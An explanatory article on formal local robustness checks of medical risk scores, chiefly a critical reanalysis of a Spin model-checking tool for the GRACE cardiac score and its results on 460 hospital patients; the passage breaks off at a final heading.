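# Formal Checks of a Medical Risk Model Around a Single Patient

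## Local checks on a risk model: the basic ideas

A medical risk model is a formula or computer program that turns a patient's measurements into an estimate of risk, and usually a category such as high or low. A local formal check either proves that the model gives the same category for every combination of measurements close to one patient's own, or finds a nearby combination that changes the category.

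A patient has mildly raised blood pressure, 134 over 84 mmHg. Her doctor enters her age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details into the PREVENT equations, a set of formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and gets 7.3%. At a risk of 7.5% or higher, a patient with blood pressure in this range should start drug treatment, according to the American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025). Below that threshold, the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) recommends three to six months of lifestyle changes first, with medication only if those fail. Would her risk have reached the threshold if the cuff had shown 138 instead of 134?

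Readings do move by that much. Mamun, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification*, compared three readings taken in one visit from each of 9,275 adults in Bangladesh. The systolic pressure (the upper figure) had a within-person standard deviation of 3.47 mmHg. Only 5.58% of the adults changed category between the first reading and the average of the next two, but the changes clustered around the survey's threshold of 140/90. Of the people whose first reading was less than 5 mmHg above the threshold, 46.28% fell below it on the later readings, compared with 0.40% of those who began 20 mmHg or more above it. Some of that fall is regression towards the mean, since an unusually high first reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

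With a single measurement, anyone can subtract to see how close a patient is to the threshold. A risk model combines many measurements, so simple subtraction no longer gives that distance.

### Scores, boundaries and neighbourhoods

A typical risk score adds up weighted indicators, such as blood pressure or a known history of a condition, and the total determines the patient's risk category, as Martins, Barbosa and colleagues explain in *Online Verification through Model Checking of Medical Critical Intelligent Systems*. Their test case was GRACE, a widely used score for heart patients. If x is the list of a patient's values, s(x) is the total and t is the threshold for high risk, then the model's category f(x) is "high" when s(x) ≥ t and "low" otherwise.

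Each input of the model, such as age, heart rate or systolic pressure, is a risk factor. The risk-factor space is the set of all combinations of their values, and each patient is one point in it. The decision boundary is the surface where the model's risk category changes. With two risk factors, the boundary is a straight line if the score weights them in proportion to their values, and stepped if it awards a fixed number of points for each age or pressure band. With eight risk factors, the boundary can't be drawn, and a neural network's boundary may bend in ways that nobody designed.

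A check needs a stated region around the patient, her neighbourhood, written N(x). The usual choice is a box, in which each risk factor varies independently within its own interval: systolic pressure up or down by 5 mmHg, say, and creatinine (a waste product in the blood that indicates kidney function) by 0.1 mg/dL. The model is locally robust at x if

for every x' in N(x), f(x') = f(x).

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses this definition, which takes as its reference point whatever category the model gives the patient, right or wrong. Some other definitions, including the one in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), start from the correct class instead. That suits a collection of labelled images, but not a patient who may or may not have a heart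 attack next month, because nobody yet knows the correct class.

### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that tries to settle the statement above. It does so by working on the negation:

there is an x' in N(x) with f(x') ≠ f(x).

A point of this kind is a counterexample. One is enough to refute local robustness, and if none can exist, local robustness holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the annual competition for neural-network verifiers uses this approach. Each specification defines what a counterexample would be, and a program proves the property by showing that no point satisfies the definition.

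The verifier can return three answers. "Proved" comes with a certificate that covers one model, one patient and one neighbourhood. "Counterexample" comes with the values that change the category. "Unknown" means that the verifier reached no result, perhaps because it ran out of time or used too coarse an approximation.

An example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how the coarseness arises. Let a and b be two rescaled risk factors, each between −1 and 1, and let a model compute a + b and a − b and then add the results. The total is 2a, so it lies between −2 and 2. A quick method that records only the range of each intermediate sum gives −2 to 2 for both, and therefore −4 to 4 for the total. If the threshold is 3.5, the category cannot change, but the quick method cannot rule out a change and returns "unknown". If the verifier cuts the box into four quarters and repeats the calculation on each,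 the upper bound on the total falls to 3, which proves that the category cannot change.

The quick method is sound, meaning that everything it reports as proved is true of the model it was given, because its ranges are sometimes too wide but never too narrow. However, it is not complete. A complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample if given enough time, and many do this by splitting the problem repeatedly, as in the four quarters above. For neural networks, the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban point out that verifiers for large networks routinely run with time limits, so even a verifier that is complete in theory can return "unknown" in practice.

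A verification method that is sound on paper can also give wrong results if the program implementing it has errors. In the 2026 competition the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties on the main set of problems, found 1,182 counterexamples and had one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. Eight of the thirteen programs had at least one result of that kind, and one early-stage program had 955. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it, but a verifier's finding that none exists is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to supply proofs of such findings.

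### Two risk factors that matter only together

Testing a few trial values can't replace a formal check, as an invented score shows. The score adds 0.4 points per mmHg of systolic pressure and 20 points per mg/dL of creatinine, and the high-risk category begins at 80 points. The patient has a systolic pressure of 135 mmHg and a creatinine of 1.15 mg/dL, and the box allows changes of up to 5 mmHg and 0.1 mg/dL in either direction.

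| Systolic pressure | Creatinine | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 1.15 | 77 | low |
| 140 | 1.15 | 79 | low |
| 135 | 1.25 | 79 | low |
| 140 | 1.25 | 81 | high |

One-factor-at-a-time sensitivity analysis changes each risk factor alone while holding the others fixed. It covers the first three rows, where the category is stable, but misses the counterexample in the fourth. The same thing happens in trained models. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban give an example using a small nine-input neural network trained on breast-cancer data. Their verifier proved that the category stayed the same when the first five inputs and the eighth could vary, but it found a counterexample once the seventh could vary as well.

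Random testing does somewhat better, but it offers no guarantee. In the invented example, the high-risk part of the box is a small triangle in one corner, about 3% of the area. Twenty points drawn evenly at random miss it more often than not, and a hundred still miss it about 4% of the time. If the category changes only when many risk factors are near their limits at once, the corner is a far smaller share of the box. Any point that lands in the high-risk part is a real counterexample, but one may still exist even if every point misses.

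Some models don't need this machinery. When a score is a plain weighted sum, moving every risk factor as far as the box allows in the harmful direction gives the worst score, which here is 77 + 2 + 2 = 81. When the values come in whole steps and there are few of them, a computer can try every combination, which is also a proof. But eight risk factors with eleven values each give more than 200 million combinations for a single patient. Martins and colleagues argue that model checking, which proves a property by exploring every state that a formal description of a system can reach, is more efficient than testing or sensitivity analysis, but they report running times only for the model checker.

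The gap between a predicted probability of 7.3% and the 7.5% threshold doesn't show how much a patient's risk factors would have to change to cross it. That also depends on how quickly the probability changes with each risk factor. For example, if a patient is at 7.4% and each extra mmHg of blood pressure adds 0.01 percentage points, she would reach the threshold with a reading 10 mmHg higher. If another patient is at 7.1% and each extra mmHg adds 0.1 points, he would reach it with a reading only 4 mmHg higher, so his category is less secure even though his probability is further from the threshold.

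Neural networks often produce a confidence as well, by rescaling their raw outputs into numbers that sum to one and taking the largest. This confidence has the same limitation. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) treat the robustness of confident predictions as a separate property to verify. They report that even a network that seems secure may fail a strict version of this property, which requires that no small change to the input turn a confident answer into a different one, whatever the new answer's confidence.

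### One patient or every patient

The local checks described so far concern one patient and her neighbourhood, while a global check covers every input the model could receive. No useful risk model could meet the strictest global version of robustness, which requires f(x') = f(x) for every x and every x' in N(x). If the measurements vary continuously and the model has two categories, some possible patients must lie just either side of the decision boundary, so they are neighbours with different categories. Global definitions therefore need an exemption. Athavale and colleagues require two neighbouring inputs to receive the same category only when the network is confident about both.

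Global checks are also harder to carry out, because they compare two varying inputs with each other, while a local check compares one varying input with a known category. Local tools can handle networks with thousands of neurons (the small computing units that make up a network). Athavale and colleagues put the previous limit for their kind of global check at 15 neurons and raise it to 500. Other global properties avoid the problem at the boundary, such as the requirement that a higher creatinine level never lowers the score. For simple scores that use only yes-or-no or similar risk factors, Martins and colleagues suggest a global check instead of a local one.

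### Verification is not validation

Verification establishes whether a system meets its stated requirements. Validation establishes whether it is the right system for its purpose, which for a risk model means comparing its categories with what later happened to patients. A model can pass verification completely and still be useless. For example, a model that calls everybody low-risk is locally robust at every patient, whatever neighbourhood is chosen.

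A counterexample does not necessarily reveal a fault in the model. Any threshold has patients close to it, and its position is partly a matter of convention. *Reliability and device objectivity in oscillatory blood pressure measurement* notes that American guidelines diagnose high blood pressure from 130/80 mmHg and European ones from 140/90. For the patient at 7.3%, a counterexample 4 mmHg away would mean that the model is working as its designers intended, but that her category depends on a difference the cuff may not reliably detect, which might be a reason to measure again.

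### How much of the field is medical

*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) is a systematic review of 46 peer-reviewed studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. Newcomb and Ochoa selected the studies from 916 search results and sorted them into eight families.

| Family | What the method does | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | Computes a set containing every output the model can produce from a set of inputs | 12 |
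| SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) | Translates model and property into logical formulas for a solver | 11 |
| Model checking | Explores the states that a formal description of the system can reach | 9 |
| Runtime verification | Monitors a running system for violations | 7 |
| Integer and mixed-integer programming | Writes the search for a counterexample as linear inequalities, some with whole-number variables | 4 |
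| Shielding | Corrects unsafe actions of a learning system before they take effect | 1 |
| Control barrier functions | Scores each state for safety and keeps the system among the safe ones | 1 |
| Risk verification | Estimates from recorded runs how severe the rare worst cases are | 1 |

Of the 46 studies, 36 use reachability, SMT, model checking or integer programming, the families of methods suited to checking a statement about a box around one input. The other ten mostly concern systems that act over time, such as aircraft and robots.

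Very little of this work is medical. Newcomb and Ochoa list applications including controllers, image recognition, chatbots and 6G networks, but medicine has no entry of its own. FANNet, a model-checking method tested on a leukaemia classifier, appears under "NN on noisy inputs". The review probably understates the medical share because it covered only four digital libraries, left out preprints and required terms such as "safety-critical" and "testing", which a clinical author might never use. The GRACE study by Martins and colleagues dates from 2020, within the review's period, but is not among the 46.

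## How a model checker tests one heart patient's GRACE score

The GRACE score estimates the risk that a patient with an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one) will die or, in some versions, have a heart attack. It adds up points for eight risk factors recorded on admission to hospital. Four of them are numbers: age, heart rate, systolic pressure and creatinine. The other four are categories:

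- Killip class, which grades signs of heart failure from I to IV
- cardiac arrest on admission
- deviation of the ST segment, a part of the electrocardiogram trace
- raised cardiac enzymes, which damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

*Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* (Backus, Six and colleagues, 2011) reports that GRACE's developers did not divide patients into risk categories, so any threshold is a later addition. Martins and colleagues set the high-risk threshold at 145 points in their tool. Each time a doctor scores a patient, the tool checks whether small changes to the four numbers could move the patient across that threshold. The paper is based on Martins's master's thesis, *Verifiable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which gives the details.

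### From Python to Promela

The tool begins with an ordinary Python function, which sets the total to zero and goes through the risk factors in turn. A patient aged 40 to 49 gets 15 points for age, one aged 50 to 59 gets 29, and one aged 90 or over gets 80. The function then compares the total with 145 and returns "true" for high risk or "false" for low.

The Coimbra group chose Spin, an open-source model checker that works on descriptions written in its own language, Promela, so Martins translated the score from Python by hand. Most of it carries over line by line, but the two languages treat conditions differently. When none of the conditions in an "if" statement applies, a Python program moves on, while a Promela program gets stuck.

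Martins shows what this did to an early version of the model. Given ages from 25 to 100, Spin reported an error, and a replay of the failed run showed a patient aged 25. No branch covered ages below 40, because younger patients get no points for age. Martins fixed this by adding an "else" branch that does nothing. But with that branch, if a programmer forgets the band for ages 60 to 69, the model silently gives those patients no points instead of getting stuck and causing Spin to report an error.

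Python and Spin also handle overlapping conditions differently. If two age bands both include 60, Python uses whichever comes first, while Spin tries both and may reach two different categories for one patient. To look for such cases, Martins ran the Promela model on 460 real patients without varying any of their values, and required each category to match the one from Python. All 460 matched. Martins describes this in the thesis as a check for non-determinism, but it is also the main evidence that the hand translation is faithful. It doesn't prove that, though. Spin's certificates apply to the Promela model, so a translation error that affected none of the 460 patients could still make a certificate wrong about the Python score that the doctor sees.

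### Varying the patient's values

Two Promela commands turn the score into a local check. The first, `select`, replaces a fixed number with a free choice from a range. For a patient aged 54, `select(age : 50 .. 58)` allows nine ages, and Spin follows each choice in turn rather than drawing one at random. The model also uses `select` for the other three numbers.

| Risk factor | Range | Values in whole units, or tenths for creatinine |
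|---|---|---|
| Age | ±4 years | 9 |
| Heart rate | ±5 beats per minute | 11 |
| Systolic pressure | ±3 mmHg | 7 |
| Creatinine | ±0.1 mg/dL | 3 |

These ranges produced the published results. The sample code uses different ranges, ±3 years in the paper and ±5 years in the thesis. According to Martins, the ranges span less than half of a scoring band and leave more than 75% of the available patients with a stable category. The second criterion keeps the tool from raising too many alarms and is unrelated to how accurately a hospital measures blood pressure or creatinine.

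The second command, `assert`, comes at the end of the model. If the Python function has put the patient in the high-risk category, the line `assert(patient_in_risk == true)` requires the model to reach the same category for every combination of selected values.

Spin then generates a C program that carries out the search. Each state in the search consists of the current position in the model and the value of every variable. The program follows one set of choices to the end, tests the assertion, then goes back to the latest choice with an untried option and tries it. It stores the states it has visited so it doesn't explore them twice. If the assertion fails, the program stops and records the choices that led to the failure, which give the values of the counterexample. If no untried options remain, every combination has the same category and the tool labels the patient's risk assessment "confident".

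On a laptop processor, the search stored 61,036 states on average and took 0.03 seconds, with no patient needing more than 0.05 seconds. It used about 131.5 MB of memory, nearly all of it fixed overhead, since runs without any variation used 128.7 MB. The reported times seem to exclude compilation time, although the program must be recompiled for each patient because the patient's values are written into the model.

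The box contains 9 × 11 × 7 × 3 = 2,079 combinations, and Spin stored about 29 states for each on average, compared with 34 in a run on a single combination. Spin was therefore going through the combinations almost one by one, with only a little work shared between them.

AI4Europe's catalogue entry *VERIFAI* offers the tool for download with its source code and one artificial patient. Anyone can therefore repeat the procedure, though not on the hospital's records. According to the entry, the tool estimates whether confidence in a forecast exceeds a threshold the user sets. In the published method, the user instead sets the widths of the ranges, and the answer is only yes or no.

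### One patient worked through by hand

The paper gives the points for only three age bands, so a worked example needs another source for the rest. The official formulas appear in *Methods and formulas used to calculate the GRACE Risk Scores* (2010), by the Center for Outcomes Research, University of Massachusetts Medical School. Of these, only the formula for death or heart attack during the hospital stay gives 80 points for age 90 and over, as the paper does.

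A rule in the thesis is also evidence for the same formula. Spin proved that patients aged 90 or over with Killip class III or IV are always high-risk. In this formula, they score at least 80 + 67 = 147 points. In the formula for death alone, they could score as few as 100 + 39 = 139, so the rule would fail.

In the example below, the age points come from the paper and the other points come from the formula for death or heart attack. The patient is a 54-year-old man with ST deviation but normal enzymes, no signs of heart failure and no cardiac arrest.

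| Risk factor | His value | Points | Range checked | Lowest points | Highest points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 54 | 29 | 50 to 58 | 29 | 29 |
| Heart rate | 80 | 8 | 75 to 85 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Systolic pressure | 100 | 45 | 97 to 103 | 43.5 | 46.2 |
| Creatinine | 1.0 | 7 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| ST deviation | present | 67 | fixed | 67 | 67 |
| Other three categories | Killip I, none, normal | 0 | fixed | 0 | 0 |
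| Total | | 156 | | 152.5 | 159.2 |

Low blood pressure is a bad sign in these patients, so the points for systolic pressure fall as the pressure rises. Even the lowest total in the box is above 145, so the man's high-risk classification is locally robust and Spin would find no counterexample.

### Why the last digit of a patient's age matters

Now take a man of 52 whose other values are the same. He also scores 156, because everyone in their fifties gets 29 points for age. But his age range runs from 48 to 56, and ages 48 and 49 get only 15 points. His lowest total is 138.5, which puts him in the low-risk category. Changing only his age to 49 would also put him there, since it brings his total down to 142.

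The official formula has no such jump. It adds 1.3 or 1.4 points for each year of age between 30 and 90. When the formula's age points replace the paper's, the lowest total is 150.5 for the 54-year-old man and 147.7 for the 52-year-old, so both are robustly high-risk. The formula's conversion table gives the younger man a risk of 11%, or 10% if he were 49.

A range of ±4 years covers nine ages, so it fits inside a ten-year band only if the patient's age ends in 4 or 5. The exceptions are patients under 36 or over 93, whose bands are open-ended. For everyone else, the score jumps somewhere in that range, by 14 points if the jump is between the forties and the fifties. In the official formula, by contrast, the same range changes the score by 10.4 to 11.2 points for every patient aged 34 to 86.

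The tool's result therefore depends partly on where the score divides age into bands. If the check varied age by ±3 years, ages ending in 3, 4, 5 or 6 would stay within one band. With ±5 years, no age would. Spin's result is correct for the score it was given, which drops by 14 points between the ages of 50 and 49. But a doctor who learns that the 52-year-old man is close to the threshold may think his condition is borderline, when the result comes from how the score rounds age.

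### What the fixed categories hide

The four category factors stay fixed within the box. Martins and colleagues reason that patients in different categories differ too much medically to count as neighbours. That is sensible for cardiac arrest, which a patient either has had or has not had.

Whether cardiac enzymes count as raised depends on a separate threshold. In the hospital data that the Coimbra group used, "raised" means more than 0.1 ng/ml of troponin I, a protein from heart muscle. *GRACE scores or high-sensitivity troponin for timing of coronary angiography* sets the threshold at 14 ng/l of a related protein, troponin T. In the official formula for death or heart attack, crossing the threshold adds 54 points, far more than the four numbers combined can add within the box. A patient with 100 points and troponin just below the threshold would pass the local check as robustly low-risk,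 even though a slightly higher troponin result would raise the score to 154.

A certificate from this tool therefore assumes that all four categories are right. One way to relax this assumption would be to let troponin vary as a number and have the model compute its category.

### Several scores under one name

GRACE is a family of models that differ in how they treat continuous risk factors. The table compares their points for age.

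| Version | Age 40–49 | Age 50–59 | Oldest patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martins and colleagues | 15 | 29 | 80 (from 90) |
| Official, death or heart attack in hospital | 13 rising towards 27 | 27 rising towards 40 | 80 (from 90) |
| Official, death in hospital | 17 rising towards 33 | 33 rising towards 50 | 100 (from 90) |
| *Machine learning models’ assessment* | 18 | 36 | 91 (over 80) |

The last row comes from a study that used GRACE as the clinical reference for machine-learning models and printed the whole score in bands.

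Scoring by bands is convenient on paper. Guideline Central's *AHA NSTE-ACS Guidelines*, a pocket card for doctors, gives 53 points to any systolic pressure from 80 to 99 mmHg. In the official formula for death in hospital, the points fall smoothly from 58 at 80 mmHg to 48 at 100, so the card's figure is the midpoint. A doctor using the card and a doctor using software can therefore get totals several points apart for the same patient.

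Newer versions of the score no longer use bands. According to *GRACE scores or high-sensitivity troponin for timing of coronary angiography*, doctors can work out the original score from a printed chart, while GRACE 1.0 and 2.0 come as web calculators and phone apps. GRACE 2.0 uses smooth curves for age, heart rate, systolic pressure and creatinine, so the last digit of a patient's age has no special effect. A certificate for the banded score does not cover the smooth versions, so a hospital that switched to GRACE 2.0 would have to run its checks again on the new model.

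### The same answer from thirty lookups

The table for the man of 54 settled his case without any search, and the same method works for every patient. The score has the form

s(x) = c + p₁(age) + p₂(heart rate) + p₃(systolic pressure) + p₄(creatinine),

where c is the total for the four fixed factors and each p gives the points for one of the others. In a box, each risk factor varies independently, so all four can take their lowest-scoring values at the same time. The lowest total in the box is therefore exactly c plus the four separate minimums, and the highest is c plus the four maximums. A high-risk patient is locally robust if the lowest total is at least 145. A low-risk patient is locally robust if the highest total is below 145.

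Finding these minimums and maximums takes one lookup for each value in the ranges, or 9 + 11 + 7 + 3 = 30 lookups. The method is sound and complete. When the category can change, it returns a counterexample, which is the combination of values that gives the extreme total.

The check can be even shorter because GRACE points never fall as age, heart rate or creatinine rises, and never rise with systolic pressure. The highest and lowest scores are therefore always at the ends of the ranges, and eight lookups are enough to find them. They also cover values between the steps, such as a creatinine of 0.95, which Spin does not check.

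For the regression model behind the original score, the check shrinks to a single comparison. The Center for Outcomes Research gives the model's coefficients for death in hospital. Each year of age adds 0.0531 to the logarithm of the odds, each heartbeat per minute adds 0.0087, each mmHg of systolic pressure subtracts 0.0168 and each mg/dL of creatinine adds 0.1823. The largest change within the box is therefore

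4 × 0.0531 + 5 × 0.0087 + 3 × 0.0168 + 0.1 × 0.1823 ≈ 0.325,

and it is the same for every patient. It multiplies or divides the odds of death by about 1.38. A patient's category is secure if the odds differ from those at the threshold by more than that factor. The Center's own example is a 57-year-old with a predicted risk of 21.7%, and across the box that risk runs from 16.7% to 27.7%. About two-thirds of the change comes from age, the one number in the box that a hospital usually knows exactly.

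### Is model checking more efficient?

For GRACE, model checking does not appear to be more efficient than testing and sensitivity analysis. Martins and colleagues claim that it is more efficient because it expands a graph of the states that the model can reach.

Testing the Python function on all 2,079 combinations should take a laptop a few milliseconds. Because the test covers every combination, it proves exactly what Spin proves with 61,036 stored states.

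Sensitivity analysis that changes one risk factor at a time uses the same 30 values as the shortcut. It can miss a counterexample if the analyst considers each change separately, as with the invented score for blood pressure and creatinine. But in an additive score the changes don't affect one another, so the analyst can get the exact answer by adding the worst change for each factor.

The gap between Spin and the shortcut widens as the model grows. If the score had four more numerical risk factors, each with eleven values in its range, the box would hold about 30 million combinations. At the speeds reported for GRACE, Spin would need several minutes and tens of gigabytes of memory for each patient, while the shortcut would need 74 lookups.

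The claim could hold for models that are not simple sums. If a score gave extra points for low blood pressure only when the heart rate was above 100, the worst blood pressure would depend on the heart rate. The separate minimums might never occur together, so adding them up would no longer give the exact range. Finding that range would require searching the combinations or reasoning about them more cleverly.

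Even then, Spin would beat plain testing only if it could avoid repeating work when different combinations lead to the same state. The Coimbra model benefits little from this because each state includes the selected age, heart rate and other values, so two combinations with equal totals still count as different states. If the model erased each value after adding its points, combinations with the same running total would merge, and Spin would continue from that total only once. A clinical flowchart could save even more work, because an early test often makes most of the later measurements irrelevant.

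Model checking also suits devices that act over time, such as a pump that responds to a series of readings. The order of events matters in these devices, and a table of minimums can't represent it. For larger risk models, Martins suggests trying symbolic model checkers or SMT solvers. These work on logical formulas and can handle a whole range of values at once, whereas Spin takes them one at a time.

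### Checking a whole score

The thesis also includes global checks of GRACE and two older scores for the same kind of patient, PURSUIT and TIMI. Martins first checked that every input leads to a category, then that each score obeys two rules, including the one about patients aged 90 or over. Spin found no violations.

| Score | Every input gets a category: states | Time | Memory | Rules hold: states | Time | Memory |
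|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 125 million | 85 s | 9.2 GB | 182 million | 235 s | 13.2 GB |
| PURSUIT | 2,560 | 0.04 s | 0.13 GB | 3,600 | 0.04 s | 0.13 GB |
| TIMI | 12,800 | 0.04 s | 0.13 GB | 1,540 | 0.03 s | 0.13 GB |

The first check was almost certain to pass, because Martins ran it on the version in which every "if" statement has an "else". But it did show that Spin could reach all 187 steps of the GRACE model, so none of the scoring rules was dead code.

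GRACE takes much more work to check than TIMI because four of its risk factors are numerical. TIMI, as Backus and colleagues describe it, consists of seven yes-or-no items worth one point each, so there are only 128 possible combinations of answers, few enough to list in full.

For GRACE, Martins used a coarser grid than in the local checks. Age, heart rate and systolic pressure varied in steps of ten and creatinine in steps of 0.1, which gives about 5.7 million combinations. Steps of one would give 4.7 billion, and at the same rate Spin would take nearly 20 hours and use about 7.6 terabytes of memory.

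A banded score doesn't need a finer grid, though, as long as the coarse one has a point in every band. Steps of ten years starting at age 20 land once in each ten-year band, and all patients in a band get the same points. The banded table in *Machine learning models’ assessment* has six bands for age, six for heart rate, seven for systolic pressure, seven for creatinine, four Killip classes and three yes-or-no items. These form 56,448 combinations, fewer than the average number of states Spin stored for the box around a single Coimbra patient.

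Martins argues that global checks may become infeasible for complex models, and that local checks can then replace them. GRACE is a weak example, since even the slower of its two global checks took less than four minutes, and both need repeating only when the score changes. The better argument for a local check is that it can show whether a man of 52 is close to the threshold, which nobody can tell from a proof about all patients over 90.

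### Mistakes in the rules themselves

A verifier proves the statement it is given, which may not be the one its user intended. The rules for the global checks show how this can happen.

TIMI gives one point for being 65 or older. The two rules in the thesis imply that the high-risk category begins at four points, so younger patients need four of the other six items and older patients need three. The second rule is worded for patients "aged 65 or older", but the formula printed under it uses `age<65`. A patient under 65 with three items has three points and is low-risk, which violates the printed formula. Spin should have reported this violation, but the thesis records no conflicts, so the error is probably in the printed table and not in the file that Spin read.

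This mistake would have been easy to catch because the printed formula is too strong, so Spin would return a counterexample. A formula that is too weak is more dangerous. If the rule for older patients had required four items instead of three, Spin would have proved it, and the output would not have shown that the case of exactly three items was unchecked.

The thesis's sample code for GRACE contains a formula of this weaker kind. The rule should be that at every moment, if the patient is 90 or over with a Killip class above II, the model eventually returns "high risk". In the sample code, the brackets attach "always" to the condition alone, so the formula requires an eventual high-risk result only if the patient is 90 or over with a Killip class above II at every moment of the run. Promela sets all numbers to zero at the start, so the age is 0 at the first moment, the condition is never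 met, and any score would satisfy the formula. The table of rules elsewhere in the thesis has the brackets in the right place.

Even the correct rules are weak. Martins had planned to consult a medical expert but, because of the pandemic, derived the rules by inspecting the scores instead. The rules can therefore reveal translation errors but not medical ones. Both GRACE rules and both TIMI rules also describe only patients who must be high-risk, so a faulty program that put everybody in the high-risk category would pass all four. One of the PURSUIT rules requires patients under 50 to be low-risk, and a similar rule for GRACE or TIMI would expose this fault.

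## What 460 hospital records showed about patients near the threshold

A certificate from the GRACE tool proves that a patient's category is stable, but not that it is right. To see whether stable categories are more often right, Martins and colleagues ran the tool on the records of 460 patients whose outcomes were already known.

Santa Cruz Hospital in Oeiras, Portugal, admitted these patients between March 1999 and July 2001. All had an acute coronary syndrome without ST elevation, the electrocardiogram pattern that usually marks a fully blocked artery. According to Martins, their average age was 63, 78.5% were men, 86% had no signs of heart failure and none had a cardiac arrest on admission. Within 30 days, 33 (7.2%) had died or had a heart attack, the events that a high-risk category is meant to predict.

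The tool found no counterexample for 384 patients and labelled them "confident". For the other 76 it found one, and labelled them "not confident".

### From published rates to patients

Martins and colleagues compare the two groups on four measures. Accuracy is the share of all patients whose category matched their outcome. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an event whom the score put in the high-risk category, and specificity is the share of patients without an event whom it put in the low-risk category. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, the share of high-risk patients who went on to have an event. F1 stays low if either of them is low.

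| Group | Patients | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 460 | 0.5522 | 0.7941 | 0.5329 | 0.2077 |
| Confident | 384 | 0.5730 | 0.8065 | 0.5524 | 0.2336 |
| Not confident | 76 | 0.4605 | 1.0000 | 0.4459 | 0.0889 |

The paper gives no counts, but they can be worked out from the rates. In a group of 76, the only fraction that rounds to 0.4459 is 33/74, so the "not confident" group had 74 patients without an event and two with an event. Since sensitivity was 1, both patients with an event were in the high-risk category. The "confident" group therefore had 31 patients with an event and 353 without, and its rates of 0.8065 and 0.5524 correspond to 25 of the 31 and 195 of the 353.

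| Group | Events | Events rated high-risk | Non-events | Non-events rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 31 | 25 | 353 | 195 |
| Not confident | 2 | 2 | 74 | 33 |

The other columns can be calculated from these counts. Accuracy is (25 + 195)/384 = 0.573 in the first group and (2 + 33)/76 = 0.461 in the second. F1 is twice the number of correctly predicted events, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the missed events. It is 50/(50 + 158 + 6) = 0.234 in the first group and 4/(4 + 41 + 0) = 0.089 in the second.

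The row for all patients implies 34 events, since its sensitivity of 0.7941 is 27/34 and its specificity of 0.5329 is 227/426, but the groups add up to 33. One low-risk patient seems to count as a missed event in that row and as a correct low-risk rating in the group rows. The cause may be a difference in time limits. The thesis describes the events as falling within 30 days but sets a limit of 40 days in a later experiment, so a patient with an event between days 30 and 40 would count in one analysis and not the other.

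### Two events among the flagged patients

The perfect sensitivity in the "not confident" group is based on only two patients, both identified correctly, so the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%. If GRACE identified events near the boundary as often as it did elsewhere, it would identify both events about 65% of the time.

The six missed events are more informative. These six patients had an event despite a low-risk rating, and all of them were in the "confident" group. A hospital that used the tool to decide which ratings to recheck would not have rechecked any of theirs.

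### Testing the accuracy gap

Accuracy was 57.3% in the "confident" group and 46.1% in the other, a gap of 11.2 percentage points. The standard test for two proportions pools the groups (255 correct out of 460, or 55.4%) and gives a standard error of 6.2 points for the gap. The gap is 1.80 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 23.5 points, so the data suggest a real difference but don't establish one.

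Performance falls further in the smaller group than it rises in the larger one because of the groups' sizes. Overall accuracy is an average of the two groups weighted by size, and one group is five times as large as the other, so the smaller one must be five times as far from the average, whichever patients are in it. The larger fall is therefore not evidence for Martins's claim that the tool has located a region where GRACE does badly.

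The F1 score fell more sharply, from 0.23 in the "confident" group to 0.09 in the other, and the difference in event rates accounts for the entire fall. Martins and colleagues cite the scores as further evidence of a clear distinction, but F1 depends heavily on how common events are, and they made up 8.1% of the first group and 2.6% of the second. If the "confident" group's sensitivity and specificity applied unchanged to a group with two events and 74 non-events, F1 would be 0.088, close to the observed 0.089.

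Accuracy can mislead when events are rare. A model that put all 460 patients in the low-risk category would be 92.8% accurate but miss every event. GRACE is only 55% accurate because it put 226 patients in the high-risk category, and 199 of them had no event. Nearly all the classifications counted as errors are therefore false alarms, and the comparison looks quite different when the two categories are considered separately.

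| Category | Tool's label | Patients | Had an event | Category matched outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Confident | 183 | 25 | 13.7% |
| High-risk | Not confident | 43 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Low-risk | Confident | 201 | 6 | 97.0% |
| Low-risk | Not confident | 33 | 0 | 100% |

A low-risk rating was right for all 33 patients whom the tool flagged as "not confident". A high-risk rating was usually a false alarm, even when the tool labelled it "confident". The tool's label had a correlation of only 0.08 with correctness, compared with 0.86 for the GRACE category alone, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. To guess whether the score was right, a doctor could have ignored the tool's label and looked only at the patient's category.

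Martins and colleagues conclude that patients close to the decision boundary tend to be misclassified. Among high-risk patients, false alarms made up 95% of the flagged cases and 86% of the rest. Among low-risk patients, misclassification was less common in the flagged cases than in the rest. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The researchers also observe that GRACE tends to rate patients near the boundary as high-risk, but the evidence for this is similarly weak. Of the flagged patients, 57% had that rating, compared with 48% of the others (p-value about 0.15).

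Martins also used the same 460 patients to choose the tool's ranges and to measure its performance, and did not test whether the gap would appear at a second hospital or in a held-out group.

### Why a secure category can be wrong

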